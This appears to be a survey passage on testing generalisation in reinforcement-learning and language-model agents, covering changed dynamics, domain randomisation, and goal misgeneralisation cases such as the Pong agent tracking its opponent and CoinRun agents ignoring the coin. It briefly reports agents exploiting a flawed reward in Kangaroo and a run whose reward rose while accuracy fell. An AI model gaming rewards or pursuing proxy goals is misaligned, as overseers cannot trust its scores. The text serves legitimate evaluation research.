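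Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, proved the equivalent result for rankings of AI agents. An agent's score depends on the tasks and on the scaffold, the software that connects a language model to its tools. Adding tasks cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from testing with only a few scaffolds. In their data, even unlimited tasks would have raised the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

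The extra term makes sense only if the tester draws slipperiness levels at random from a range that matters in practice. A tester who picks one dry floor and one icy floor by hand would do better to report the results separately, because a robot that always succeeds on one and always fails on the other would average 50%.

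## What tests with changed dynamics show

Suppose the robot has trained on a floor where it never slips. Researchers then make the floor slippery, so that up to one step in ten goes wrong, but keep the map the same. If the robot still collects nearly all the available points, they can claim that its policy copes with that amount of slipping on that map. The result is not evidence that the policy would cope with one step in four going wrong, or with a worn motor. The same limit applies to changes that aren't physical, such as an altered rule in an Atari game.

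A policy can cope with changed dynamics by tolerating the change or by adapting to it. A tolerant policy keeps doing what it learned in training, which still works well enough. An adaptive policy changes its behaviour once it has evidence of the change. Both can earn the same score, so showing that a policy adapts requires a further comparison, usually with a policy that has no memory.

### A slippery floor

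The short route to the charger passes four tiles beside the drop. Suppose the robot slips over the edge on each tile with probability p, and loses the full 4 points for the route even if it falls. It crosses safely with probability (1 − p)⁴, so the expected return is

10(1 − p)⁴ − 4

If slips on the long route do no harm, it is still worth 2 points.

| Slip probability on each tile | Chance of a fall on the short route | Return, short route | Return, long route |
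|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.0 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 19% | 4.1 | 2 |
| 0.10 | 34% | 2.6 | 2 |
| 0.12 | 40% | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 59% | 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.30 | 76% | −1.6 | 2 |

The routes are equally good when (1 − p)⁴ = 0.6, which gives p ≈ 0.12.

A robot trained at p = 0 learns the short route, which is optimal there. With the same policy at p = 0.2, it falls in 59% of episodes and averages 0.1 points, although the long route would earn 2. Testing with new training seeds or new dry-floor maps would not have revealed this. A robot trained at p = 0.2 takes the long route, but on a dry floor it earns 4 points less in every episode than it would on the short route.

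No fixed route is best on both floors. If half of all episodes take place on each, the choices compare as follows:

| Policy | Dry floor | Slippery floor (p = 0.2) | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 6 | 0.1 | 3.05 | 0.1 |
| Always long | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Short if dry, long if slippery | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A robot trained to maximise average performance would always take the short route, while one trained to maximise worst-case performance would favour the long one. A robot that can tell the floors apart can do well on both measures.

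### Fixed, random and extreme parameters

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Packer, Gao and colleagues made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks. In the fixed version, physical parameters kept their default values. In the random version, the program drew each parameter from a range around the default at the start of every episode. In the extreme version, it drew them from bands on either side of that range. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, motor power was 0.75 in the fixed version, 0.60 to 0.90 in the random one, and either 0.40 to 0.60 or 0.90 to 1.10 in the extreme one. The robot's density and friction also varied.

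The researchers trained each algorithm on each version and tested it on all three, which gave nine training-test pairs. They counted how often the agent reached a goal, such as walking 20 metres, and calculated three summary scores:

- **Default** is the success rate after training and testing on the fixed version.
- **Interpolation** is the success rate after training and testing on the random version.
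- **Extrapolation** combines three pairs: fixed to random, fixed to extreme, and random to extreme.

With a simple network, PPO averaged 78% in the default setting, 71% in interpolation and 48% in extrapolation. On Hopper it scored 86%, 40% and 10%. The drops are this large partly because Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the fixed version would struggle on the random one and fail on the extreme one.

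The extrapolation score is the geometric mean of the three success rates, which is the cube root of their product. If any rate is zero, the score is zero. A score of 48% could come from three rates of 48%, or from rates of 80%, 20% and 70%. Someone who plans to train on varied conditions needs only the random-to-extreme rate, which cannot be recovered from the combined score.

This probably happened on the pendulum task. PPO never learned to balance the fixed pendulum, so its default score was 0%. Its extrapolation score was also 0%, but two of the three rates behind that score came from policies trained on the fixed version, so the zero may have nothing to do with the policies trained on the random one. Without the pendulum, PPO's three averages would have been 94%, 78% and 58%.

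A task can also be easier outside the training range. On MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, PPO scored 90% in extrapolation and 84% in interpolation. Packer and colleagues found that the car got a strong push in much of the extreme range, which made the hill easy to climb.

In *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Sigaud and colleagues (2019) tested generalisation both to parameters that stay fixed, such as a robot's mass, and to noise that changes at every step. They found that comparing algorithms by training return led to the wrong choice when the aim was to generalise.

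### Training on varied dynamics

The simplest response is domain randomisation, which redraws the parameters during training. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest average return:

choose π to maximise the average of J(π, c) over contexts c drawn from p(c)

Haridevan and colleagues trained two policies for a simulated drone that balances a pendulum, one with fixed parameters and the other with the mass, inertia and motor response varying by up to 10% either way. Over 1,000 test episodes with randomised parameters, the policy trained with fixed parameters averaged a reward of 440 and the other averaged 643. During training, the fixed-parameter policy had scored higher, 428 to 398.

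Domain randomisation needs a simulator with adjustable physics, or at least full records of what happened in each setting. In *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied a case where developers can train in only one setting and receive only a score from the others. For example, a company might let an outside team test a policy on its private network without sharing the network's logs.

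The GERS method changes the reward used in training. It starts from a PPO policy trained in the default setting. A search program then proposes 60 altered reward functions, and PPO briefly trains a copy of the policy with each. The program scores the copies on 25 validation settings using the original reward, keeps the best one, and uses all the scores to propose better reward functions. It repeats this for up to 100 rounds.

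The final test used 100 unseen settings, with two physical parameters scaled to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The comparison with domain randomisation used the default setting and all 25 validation settings for training. These are the average returns over five trials:

| Task | PPO, one setting | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 527 | 907 | 927 |
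| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

Both methods beat PPO on every task, and neither consistently beat the other. GERS needed up to about 490 million training steps after the initial policy, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation. It also selected the best of thousands of briefly trained policies. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that this selection may account for some of the gain and suggest repeating the experiment without changing the reward.

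GERS trained in a single setting, but its validation settings came from the same range as the test settings, so the results are closer to interpolation than the single training setting suggests. The researchers also tried values up to 4.5 times normal. Returns stayed high on most tasks when only one parameter exceeded 3 times normal, but fell sharply when both did.

### Choosing the ranges

The grid example shows how much can depend on the range. If the slip probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to b, the average return of the short route is

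2[1 − (1 − b)⁵] / b − 4

This is about 2.7 for b = 0.2 and 1.5 for b = 0.3. Widening the range from b = 0.2 to b = 0.3 therefore changes the best fixed route from short to long, and the robot loses 4 points every time the floor is dry. If floors that slippery never occur in practice, this loss brings no benefit.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a real experiment comparing three sets of ranges for training a walking robot. The typical error in the robot's forward speed was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.20 with medium ones and 0.27 with wide ones. The choice of ranges made little difference to sideways speed or turning.

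Even training on a range that covers the test conditions may not help. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated tasks, without randomisation and with four increasingly wide sets of ranges. Mass, for example, varied from 0.85 to 1.15 times normal in the narrowest set and from 0.5 to 1.8 times in the widest. One test used values close to normal, and the other used values further out, which only the two widest sets fully covered. The wide sets did not consistently give the best results, even on the second test. On a task where a robot finger spins an object, training with the narrowest set worked well although every test value lay outside it.

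Policies trained on a wide range of parameters can rarely encounter the test conditions, even when the range includes them. Hamed and colleagues randomised five parameters, and their harder test drew all five from outer bands. If the training draws were independent, all five parameters fell in those bands in only about 3% of episodes under the second-widest ranges and about 0.2% under the widest. Many of the other training combinations were more extreme than any in the test.

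These results may not be typical, because Hamed and colleagues reported only the best training run for each condition.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends measuring the important parameters first, then randomising over the remaining uncertainty. Measuring first seems better than starting with the widest range a simulator allows. It also advises testing at both normal and held-out values. The tester should base the test range on the conditions expected in use and fix it before seeing how the policy performs. Even then, the simulated range may not resemble the behaviour of a physical robot.

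### Training for the worst case

A developer who doesn't know how often each condition will occur can try to make the worst result as good as possible. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *RobustRLlib*, give the standard objective, which in simplified notation is

choose π to maximise the minimum of J(π, P) over all P in 𝒫

Here P is one possible rule for the dynamics and 𝒫 is the set of rules the policy should withstand. The choice of policy depends on which rules the developer puts in that set. With slip probabilities from 0 to 0.1, the short route has the better worst case, 2.6 points against 2 for the other route. If the range extends to 0.2, the other route has the better worst case, even if floors that slippery are very rare.

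Some methods train an opponent that pushes the robot wherever its current policy is weakest, while others concentrate on the worst part of the training data. EPOpt, which Packer and colleagues tested, eventually trains on only the 10% of episodes with the lowest returns. Adding it to PPO raised average interpolation from 71% to 85% and extrapolation from 48% to 59%. Most of the extrapolation gain came from the pendulum task that plain PPO had failed to learn. On the other five tasks, extrapolation averaged 60% with EPOpt and 58% without it. Another algorithm, A2C, usually failed to learn even the fixed version when combined with EPOpt.

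In much more recent and broader tests, Chen and colleagues compared 14 methods designed for robustness, including worst-case training and domain randomisation, with six standard algorithms under 220 altered conditions. On a scale based on reference returns for each task, the robust methods led by 10.3 points under the mildest changes but only 5.1 under the most severe. Both groups' scores fell as the changes grew, so users would most need the robust methods' help under severe changes, where those methods had the smallest lead.

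Among the methods that learn by interacting with a simulator, domain randomisation combined with SAC did best under changed dynamics. A method designed to resist misleading observations did best when the researchers altered the robot's actions, so a method's stated purpose does not reliably predict its strengths. Chen and colleagues also tested several kinds of change together on two tasks, and the strongest methods' scores fell to less than half their normal level.

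An average score requires an estimate of how often each condition will occur, while a worst-case score requires a believable limit on how bad conditions can get. In the two-floor example, the short route has the better average only because a fall carries no penalty beyond the lost reward. If a fall also damaged the robot and lost it another 10 points, the short route's average would drop from 3.05 to about 0.1, and the long route would score better on both measures. Worst-case scores may appeal partly because some rewards understate the harm of failure.

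A policy can also earn a high return and still be unsafe. In Chen and colleagues' drawer-opening task for a robot arm, a policy trained with domain randomisation performed as well as one trained with SPiDR, a method with explicit safety limits. But 84% of the SPiDR policy's episodes stayed within the allowed joint strain, compared with none of the domain-randomised policy's.

Worst-case scores are noisy as well. The lowest of many measured averages is probably too low, so the tester should run fresh episodes in the worst settings. A setting between the tested ones could still be worse, so it helps to publish the score for every tested setting, as a grid if two parameters vary.

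### Inferring the dynamics from experience

Adaptive methods are meant to let a policy use recent observations and actions to adjust its behaviour, much as a driver who feels a car slide on one bend brakes earlier for the next. Early attempts did badly. In experiments by Packer and colleagues, a method called RL² combined with A2C succeeded in 46% of episodes on the fixed tasks, while A2C alone, with a similar kind of memory network, succeeded in 81%.

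Grooten, MacAlpine and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC*, trained a more successful method in the racing simulator Gran Turismo 7. SPARC trains two policies together. An expert policy receives the car's specifications, c, and a network called an encoder turns them into a short list of numbers, z. The other policy has no access to the specifications. It has to estimate z from the recent history, h, and training reduces the error

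average of (z − ẑ(h))²

where ẑ(h) is the estimate. Only this second policy takes the test. An older method, Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), uses the same idea but finishes training the expert before it trains the other policy.

The researchers trained on about 400 cars and tested on about 100 held-out cars with the most unusual specifications. The table gives the percentage of unseen cars that completed a lap, averaged over three training runs.

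| Information at test time | Grand Valley | Nürburgring | Catalunya Rallycross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current observation only | 95% | 82% | 100% |
| Observation and history | 93% | 87% | 99% |
| Observation and history (RMA) | 97% | 78% | 100% |
| Observation and history (SPARC) | 98% | 89% | 100% |
| Observation and car specifications | 91% | 90% | 85% |

The row for current observations is the most useful comparison because that policy has no history it can use to work out how the car handles. It still completed 95% of laps at Grand Valley, so most of the success there came from tolerance, and SPARC added about three percentage points. SPARC's benefit was larger on the much longer Nürburgring track. At Catalunya, policies with and without history finished almost every lap, and SPARC was slightly slower than the policy that used only the current observation.

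When Grooten and colleagues varied one car's power and mass well beyond the training range, SPARC completed 99.9% of the laps and the policy without history completed 98.8%. In strong simulated wind, SPARC's average return on HalfCheetah was 10,018, compared with 9,034 for RMA and 5,725 for the policy without history. On a two-legged walker, SPARC scored 2,528 and the policy without history scored 2,496, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty from five training runs.

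An update to the game then provided a less artificial test. The researchers had not chosen its changes to the physics and did not know exactly what they were, so they could not have matched their training ranges to them. Without further training, SPARC failed to finish a lap at Grand Valley with fewer than 5% of the unseen cars, while the policy that received the specifications failed with about 10%.

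Knowing a car's specifications could make a policy worse. One likely reason is that an unusual car produces numbers the network has never received, and the network may respond to them badly. Röder and colleagues found something similar on Ball-in-Cup. With gravity and string length outside the training range, their method for inferring the dynamics scored 0.37, while two methods that received the true values scored 0.23 and 0.28. On Walker with camera images, however, a method that received the true values did slightly better.

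True parameters can also leave out useful information. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) reports that on a simulated walker, RMA averaged a return of 4,930 when it used recent history and 3,389 when it used the true parameters. The paper's explanation is that recent history can show that a foot has just slipped, while friction is a fixed number.

### Changes the agent cannot detect

An agent may have no sign that a floor is slippery until it slips, whereas it can see a repainted wall immediately. *RoboAda* (2026) illustrates this delay. Its method leaves a trained robot policy unchanged and estimates how the robot's body responds to commands. When the robot moved only 30–70% as far as commanded, the estimate became accurate after four to six short batches of actions. The effect of a heavier object appeared only after the robot had picked it up.

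Such a test can be an unfair comparison of learning algorithms if the agent has to succeed before any evidence is available. In the two-floor example, a robot that knows which floor it is on can average 4 points. One that doesn't know can average at most 3.05, because its first slip beside the drop ends the episode. Testing the floor in a safe place first isn't worthwhile if the robot loses a point for every extra step, because even perfect knowledge would gain it only 0.95 points.

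One way to allow for this is to include a version of the agent that receives the hidden values. In one set of tests, *RoboAda* raised a policy's success rate from 74.5% to 91.0%, while a version with the true values reached 96.8%. The method therefore closed

(91.0 − 74.5) / (96.8 − 74.5) = 74%

of the gap. This is a useful measure but not a strict upper limit, since history-based policies sometimes beat those that know the true parameters.

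Another option is to allow several attempts and count how many the agent needs. *Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) does this for a robot that handles objects with a hidden centre of mass. The researchers divided the range of possible values into five segments, trained on segments 1, 3 and 5, and tested on all five. The robot needed more attempts on the held-out segments but still fewer than a policy that didn't adapt. Segments 2 and 4 lie between the training segments, so the result is evidence that the robot can generalise to gaps within the range, but not to values beyond it.

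A test may be an unfair measure of the algorithm and still be the right one for the robot's owner. If the floor near the drop is sometimes wet and the robot has no way to find out, it will sometimes fall, and better training alone won't prevent this. The owner can add a sensor, let the robot take a low-risk trial step, or accept the longer route.

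## When an agent passes for the wrong reason

Suppose the charger is in the top right corner of every training map, and a green line on the floor leads to it. Three robots trained on these maps could each have a different fault.

A clumsy robot never learned to get through narrow corridors, so it lacks a skill the task requires. A line-following robot reaches the charger by following the green line and wanders without it. It relies on a shortcut, a cue that works in training but that the designers never meant the task to depend on. A corner-seeking robot can find its way through any map, but it goes to the top right corner even when the charger is somewhere else. Researchers call this last fault goal misgeneralisation.

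*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) applies the term in its title only when an agent keeps the abilities it needs for the intended goal but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The agent doesn't have to want anything or represent a goal internally. In one example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and it trained alongside a bot that knew the order. When the agent's view was upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which was a loss of skill. When the bot took a wrong order instead, the agent followed it expertly past every obstacle and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them, and it scored worse than if it had done nothing.

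Telling skilful pursuit of the wrong goal from aimless movement takes some care. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One is that the agent was heading for some goal, and the other is that it was following a fixed rule for reacting to its surroundings. They diagnose goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low and, on average,

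p_goal(τ) > p_rule(τ)

Langosco and colleagues tested the method on artificial paths in a small grid. It gave a path to the goal's old position a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, and a mostly random path about 7%. They admit that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, where researchers usually have to judge from behaviour.

Shortcuts and wrong goals overlap, and *HackAtari* (2024), a paper on altered Atari games, treats them as the same thing. Separating them where possible is still useful, because a robot that wanders about is usually less dangerous than one that travels efficiently to the wrong place.

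### Why more seeds and maps do not help

The three robots behave as follows on three kinds of new map:

| New map | Clumsy robot | Line-following robot | Corner-seeking robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line leads to charger in corner | Often fails | Reaches charger | Reaches charger |
| Charger in corner, no line | Often fails | Wanders | Reaches charger |
| Line leads to charger elsewhere | Often fails | Reaches charger | Goes to empty corner |

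If a generator always puts the charger in the corner and draws a line to it, a robot's success on 1,000 such maps is good evidence that the robot will succeed on the next one, but no evidence about whether it looks for the charger, follows the line or heads for the corner. New training seeds might produce robots with different habits, but all of them could get the same score. A slippery floor would not help tell these habits apart either, because it leaves the charger and the line where they were.

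Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, state the problem formally. They call the goal that an agent might pursue by mistake a proxy goal. A level θ is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true one:

argmax J_proxy(π, θ) ⊆ argmax J_true(π, θ)

No score on such a level can count against a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly.

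A few distinguishing levels in training may not prevent the problem. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a proportion α of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy goal can then lose at most α in average training return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training stops within α of the best possible return, it may stop at such a policy. If a proportion β of levels are distinguishing after deployment, and pursuing the proxy can lose more than C on each, the policy's shortfall can exceed βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.45 after deployment. The theorem does not estimate how often this happens.

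### The Pong agent that tracks its opponent

In the Atari game Pong, players move paddles up and down to return a ball. Trained agents play it very well, and for years nobody had reason to doubt that they followed the ball.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents called SCoBots, which receive a list of objects and the distances between them and choose each move with a human-readable decision tree. The tree for Pong compared the agent's paddle with the opponent's and largely left out the ball. Pong's programmed opponent follows the ball, so the heights of the opponent's paddle and the ball have a correlation above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

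The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and ordinary neural-network agents fell to about the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that affect a network's output, had not revealed this weakness because they marked the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that plays properly.

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the SCoBots' list of objects and retrained them, the new agents could play Pong with the opponent visible or hidden. Hiding the opponent could not affect their play, because their inputs were the same either way. But the retraining showed that an agent can learn to play Pong without observing its opponent, so the shortcut was unnecessary.

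### Simplified games and the human comparison

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues looked for similar faults across many games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They used HackAtari, a collection of more than 224 variations on over 33 games, up from 50 variations on 16 games in 2024. HackAtari changes a game by overwriting values in its memory as it runs. In the "lazy" version of Pong, for example, the opponent stands still whenever the ball is travelling towards the agent.

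Most of the variations are meant to make a game easier. If an agent does worse on the easier game, it must have depended on something that the change removed or disturbed. If the game had become harder, the extra difficulty may have been to blame, and people would probably do worse too.

Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from the screen: DQN and three of its relatives (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which is designed for training on many machines at once. All the agents had trained for 200 million frames on the original games only. For each change, the researchers calculated

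change = [(altered score − random score on altered game) − (original score − random score on original game)] / |original score − random score on original game|

On Pong, random play scores about −20.6 on both versions. DQN fell from 19 to −15, which is a loss of 86%.

For comparison, people practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The paper gives the number of players as both 128 and 134, or roughly nine per game. These are some of the average scores on the original and altered games:

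| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Lazy opponent | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| Freeway | Cars stand still | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball turn red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Kangaroo | No monkeys or coconuts | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

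Of the 15 games in the human study, people improved markedly on 11 and somewhat on two. They did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers suspect that people were tired or had learned routes for the old maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, and the other algorithms generally lost more.

Blüml and colleagues picked variations on which most agents did badly, so the count of 10 is not a rate for altered games in general. One of the 10 also seems to be Bowling, where the published score for random play (63) is higher than IMPALA's original score (45) and far above the random-play score in an earlier study (23). That still leaves nine clear cases.

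The human comparison has weaknesses too. The human players all played the original game first, so some of their improvement may be practice. The sample instructions for Freeway also tell the player that the cars have stopped, which no agent was told. The players were beginners with plenty of room to improve, whereas several agents were close to the maximum score. On Breakout, IMPALA lost about three quarters of its score and still had seven times as many points as the people did. These differences don't explain why agents got worse, but they make the contrast with people look larger than it probably is.

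### Simpler, or only unfamiliar?

One objection is that the altered games are simpler for people but merely unfamiliar to agents, so a drop in score doesn't prove that the agent used a shortcut. A stationary car is easy for a person who has crossed a road before, but it may be less familiar than heavy traffic to an agent that has only experienced moving cars.

Some of the paper's results support the objection. A second version of Freeway also stops all the cars, but at the edge. M-DQN, which scored 34 on the original, scored 0.4 on one version and 40 on the other. IMPALA scored 35 on the version where M-DQN scored 0.4, and 11 on the other. If these agents had relied only on the cars' movement, each should have failed on both versions. The position of the stopped cars seems to have mattered as well.

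Kangaroo probably involves another fault. The player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a baby kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues point out that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points, so agents learn to do that. This is a mistake in the reward, not goal misgeneralisation, because the agents did what the game rewarded most. When the monkeys are removed, a score of zero may only mean that the agents never learned to climb. When Delfosse and colleagues added a reward for getting closer to the baby, their agents completed the level.

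A drop in performance on an altered game shows that a policy is fragile, which is enough for someone deciding whether to use it. Identifying the cause takes more evidence. The Pong case is convincing because it has a readable decision tree, a known correlation and a drop when that correlation breaks, while most of the other games have only the drop.

Agents that work with objects instead of raw pixels did better. SCoBots lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. When one boxer turned red, PPO fell from 99 points to −1, while a version that received only the outlines of objects stayed at 96. On lazy Pong, two agents of this kind still scored 12. Some of the advantage comes from not having to recognise objects in an unfamiliar picture. The comparison with PPO is also inexact because the outline-based agents trained for only 40 million frames. Most changes to gameplay still caused large drops.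 An object-based agent can rely on the wrong object, as the first SCoBots did in Pong, but it is easier to find out which one.

### The moved coin

In the original CoinRun study, agents seemed to generalise well, solving up to 98% of new levels, but the coin was always at the far right. Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This behaviour was consistent across training seeds.

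An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so the success rate can be misleading. A follow-up paper, also called *CoinRun* (2023), repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a stricter baseline, in which the coin was invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than this baseline, so it may not have ignored it completely.

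The agent's behaviour fit both "go right" and "go to the wall at the end", so they tested it on levels with an end wall that it could walk through. It kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. PPO also trains a critic, which predicts future reward, and the critic had learned a different wrong cue from the same training. It gave its highest values next to the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no detectable difference.

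Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels made the agents miss it far less often, and higher percentages helped further. Varying the goal's position was less efficient in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. The researchers placed the cheese at random within a region in the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region, but the agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. Occasionally putting the cheese at the opposite end of the maze might have worked better than frequently moving it a short distance, though they did not test this.

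It is hard to predict which cue an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one agent to find a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more. They trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. For about 90% of the pairs held back for checking, a single score for each object correctly predicted which one the agent would choose more often. Preferences from the first stage of training also survived the second, so an agent's latest training task may not account for everything it will pursue.

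### Breaking the link on purpose

A test should break each suspected link between a cue and the goal while changing as little else as possible. Any cue that accompanied the reward in training is suspect, such as a place, a colour, another player's movements or time. In Reveron-Fonseca's grid experiment, a clock accounted for most of an apparent advantage of memory. Shah and colleagues describe agents trained in 25-step episodes, where monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agents kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this.

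Testing one cue at a time can miss an agent that has a second cue to fall back on. For example, a robot might follow the green line if there is one and otherwise head for the corner. It reaches the charger when only the line is missing or only the charger has moved. It fails only when the line is missing and the charger has moved, so the tester needs that combination too.

Two comparisons make the result easier to interpret. Testing a policy that ignores the goal, like the agent with the invisible coin, shows how much success is accidental. The tester can also make an equally unfamiliar change that leaves the link intact. For example, to test whether the robot depends on the green line, the tester could add a green line along a wall on some maps and remove the real one on others. If the robot fails on both, the unfamiliar images may be the problem, but if it fails only without the real line,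 a shortcut is much more likely.

Where the agent goes also matters, because a robot that stops in an empty corner and one that gets stuck in a corridor both score zero but need different repairs. The tester should report the score on these maps separately, since averaging it with scores from many ordinary maps would hide it.

None of this finds a cue that nobody suspected. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a partial solution for training, which is to search for levels with high regret:

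regret(π, θ) = best possible return on θ − J(π, θ)

The corner-seeking robot's regret is zero when the charger is in the corner and high when it is elsewhere, so a search for high-regret maps should find those that expose the problem without anyone having to identify the cue first. In grid-world experiments, training on maps chosen this way prevented goal misgeneralisation more often than domain randomisation did, though not always. A tester could use the same search to choose test maps, given a simulator that can produce the unusual maps and a reward that is still correct on them.

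## How the distinctions apply to language-model agents

A language model produces text one piece at a time. When developers connect it to tools such as a command line or a web browser, it becomes an agent. It writes a command, the tool returns a result, and the model writes the next command in response. A user might ask such an agent to repair a program or free up disk space.

Training seeds, instances and dynamics all have counterparts for language-model agents. These are harder to separate than on the robot's grid, partly because the model has already trained on much of the internet and partly because another program connects the model to its tools.

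### Rewards that a program can check

Developers usually begin by pretraining the model to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. They then train it to imitate examples of good work, and often reward it for good answers after that. Verma distinguishes between rewards from a learned model of people's preferences and rewards from a program, which might test the language model's code or compare its answer with the correct one.

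*Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) is part of OpenThoughts-Agent, a project that publishes its training data. The researchers started with a model of 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) that had learned to fix software by imitating a stronger model. The model then made eight attempts at each training task, and a program scored each attempt 1 if the finished code passed every test and 0 otherwise.

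The learning algorithm, RLOO, compares each attempt with the other seven:

advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the other seven

If two of the eight attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.86, and each failed attempt has an advantage of 0 − 2/7 ≈ −0.29. After some rescaling, training makes the choices in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that task.

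This is probably why the imitation step mattered so much. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on three benchmarks from 15.1% to 21.7% with the imitation step, but only from 2.7% to 3.6% without it.

A reward computed by a program measures only what the program checks. In one of Verma's training runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while the model's accuracy fell.

### What the three tests become

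| Test | What changes for the robot | What changes for a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | The training seed | The training seed, usually with the same pretrained model |
| Unseen instances | The map | The task, such as a bug in a different program |
| Changed dynamics | Where a step takes the robot | What a tool does with a command, or the rules of the task |

Pretraining is so expensive that researchers normally repeat only the last part of training. Twenty such runs may all share a fault that the model acquired in pretraining, and more runs from the same pretrained model would not reveal it.

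Language-model agents also have evaluation noise, because a language model usually draws its words at random from a probability distribution. Raoof and colleagues therefore ran each test task three times. Verma describes a ranking that changed when the test grew from 36 samples to 500.

If a command that used to copy a file now moves it, the dynamics have changed, because the same action in the same state has a different result. If a tool does the same thing but returns its output in a new format, only the observation has changed. Renaming a tool changes the set of actions, which the usual contextual MDP holds fixed.

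A harness is the program between the model and its tools. It passes observations to the model, carries out the model's commands and determines how much of the earlier exchange the model can still use. A harness that discards more of the history worsens the agent's memory without changing the environment. A "new interface" can therefore mean a change to the environment, the agent or both.

### Three near-identical training runs

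Raoof and colleagues trained their best agent three times from the same starting model. The three averages ranged from 20.2% to 21.8% on the benchmarks they had used during development, and from 26.5% to 28.5% on unfamiliar benchmarks they had set aside until the end.

The runs differed in their seeds, in when the researchers saved the model and, in one case, in the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the model. Raoof and colleagues therefore regard the spread as a conservative estimate. The timing of the save may matter a good deal, though, because the training reward in the main run peaked at about 0.51 and later fell to 0.14.

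Three runs can be enough to show a large effect. All three beat the starting model by at least 4.6 points on the three benchmarks used for development, so the reinforcement learning very likely had an effect.

Three runs are much weaker evidence about small effects or rare failures. The standard deviation on the familiar benchmarks was 0.8 points, but with only three runs the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 5. Detecting a 1-point gain might therefore take anywhere from 3 to nearly 400 runs of each method, and each run took about 46 hours on 24 GPUs. Three successes in three runs are also consistent, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as 63%.

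The paper ranks its reinforcement-learning agent above its best imitation-only agent of the same size, with averages of 27.9% and 27.4% over seven benchmarks. That gap is much smaller than the spread between runs, so it is better to call them equal. The comparison is still interesting because the reinforcement-learning agent used about 15,000 training examples and the imitation-only agent used 100,000.

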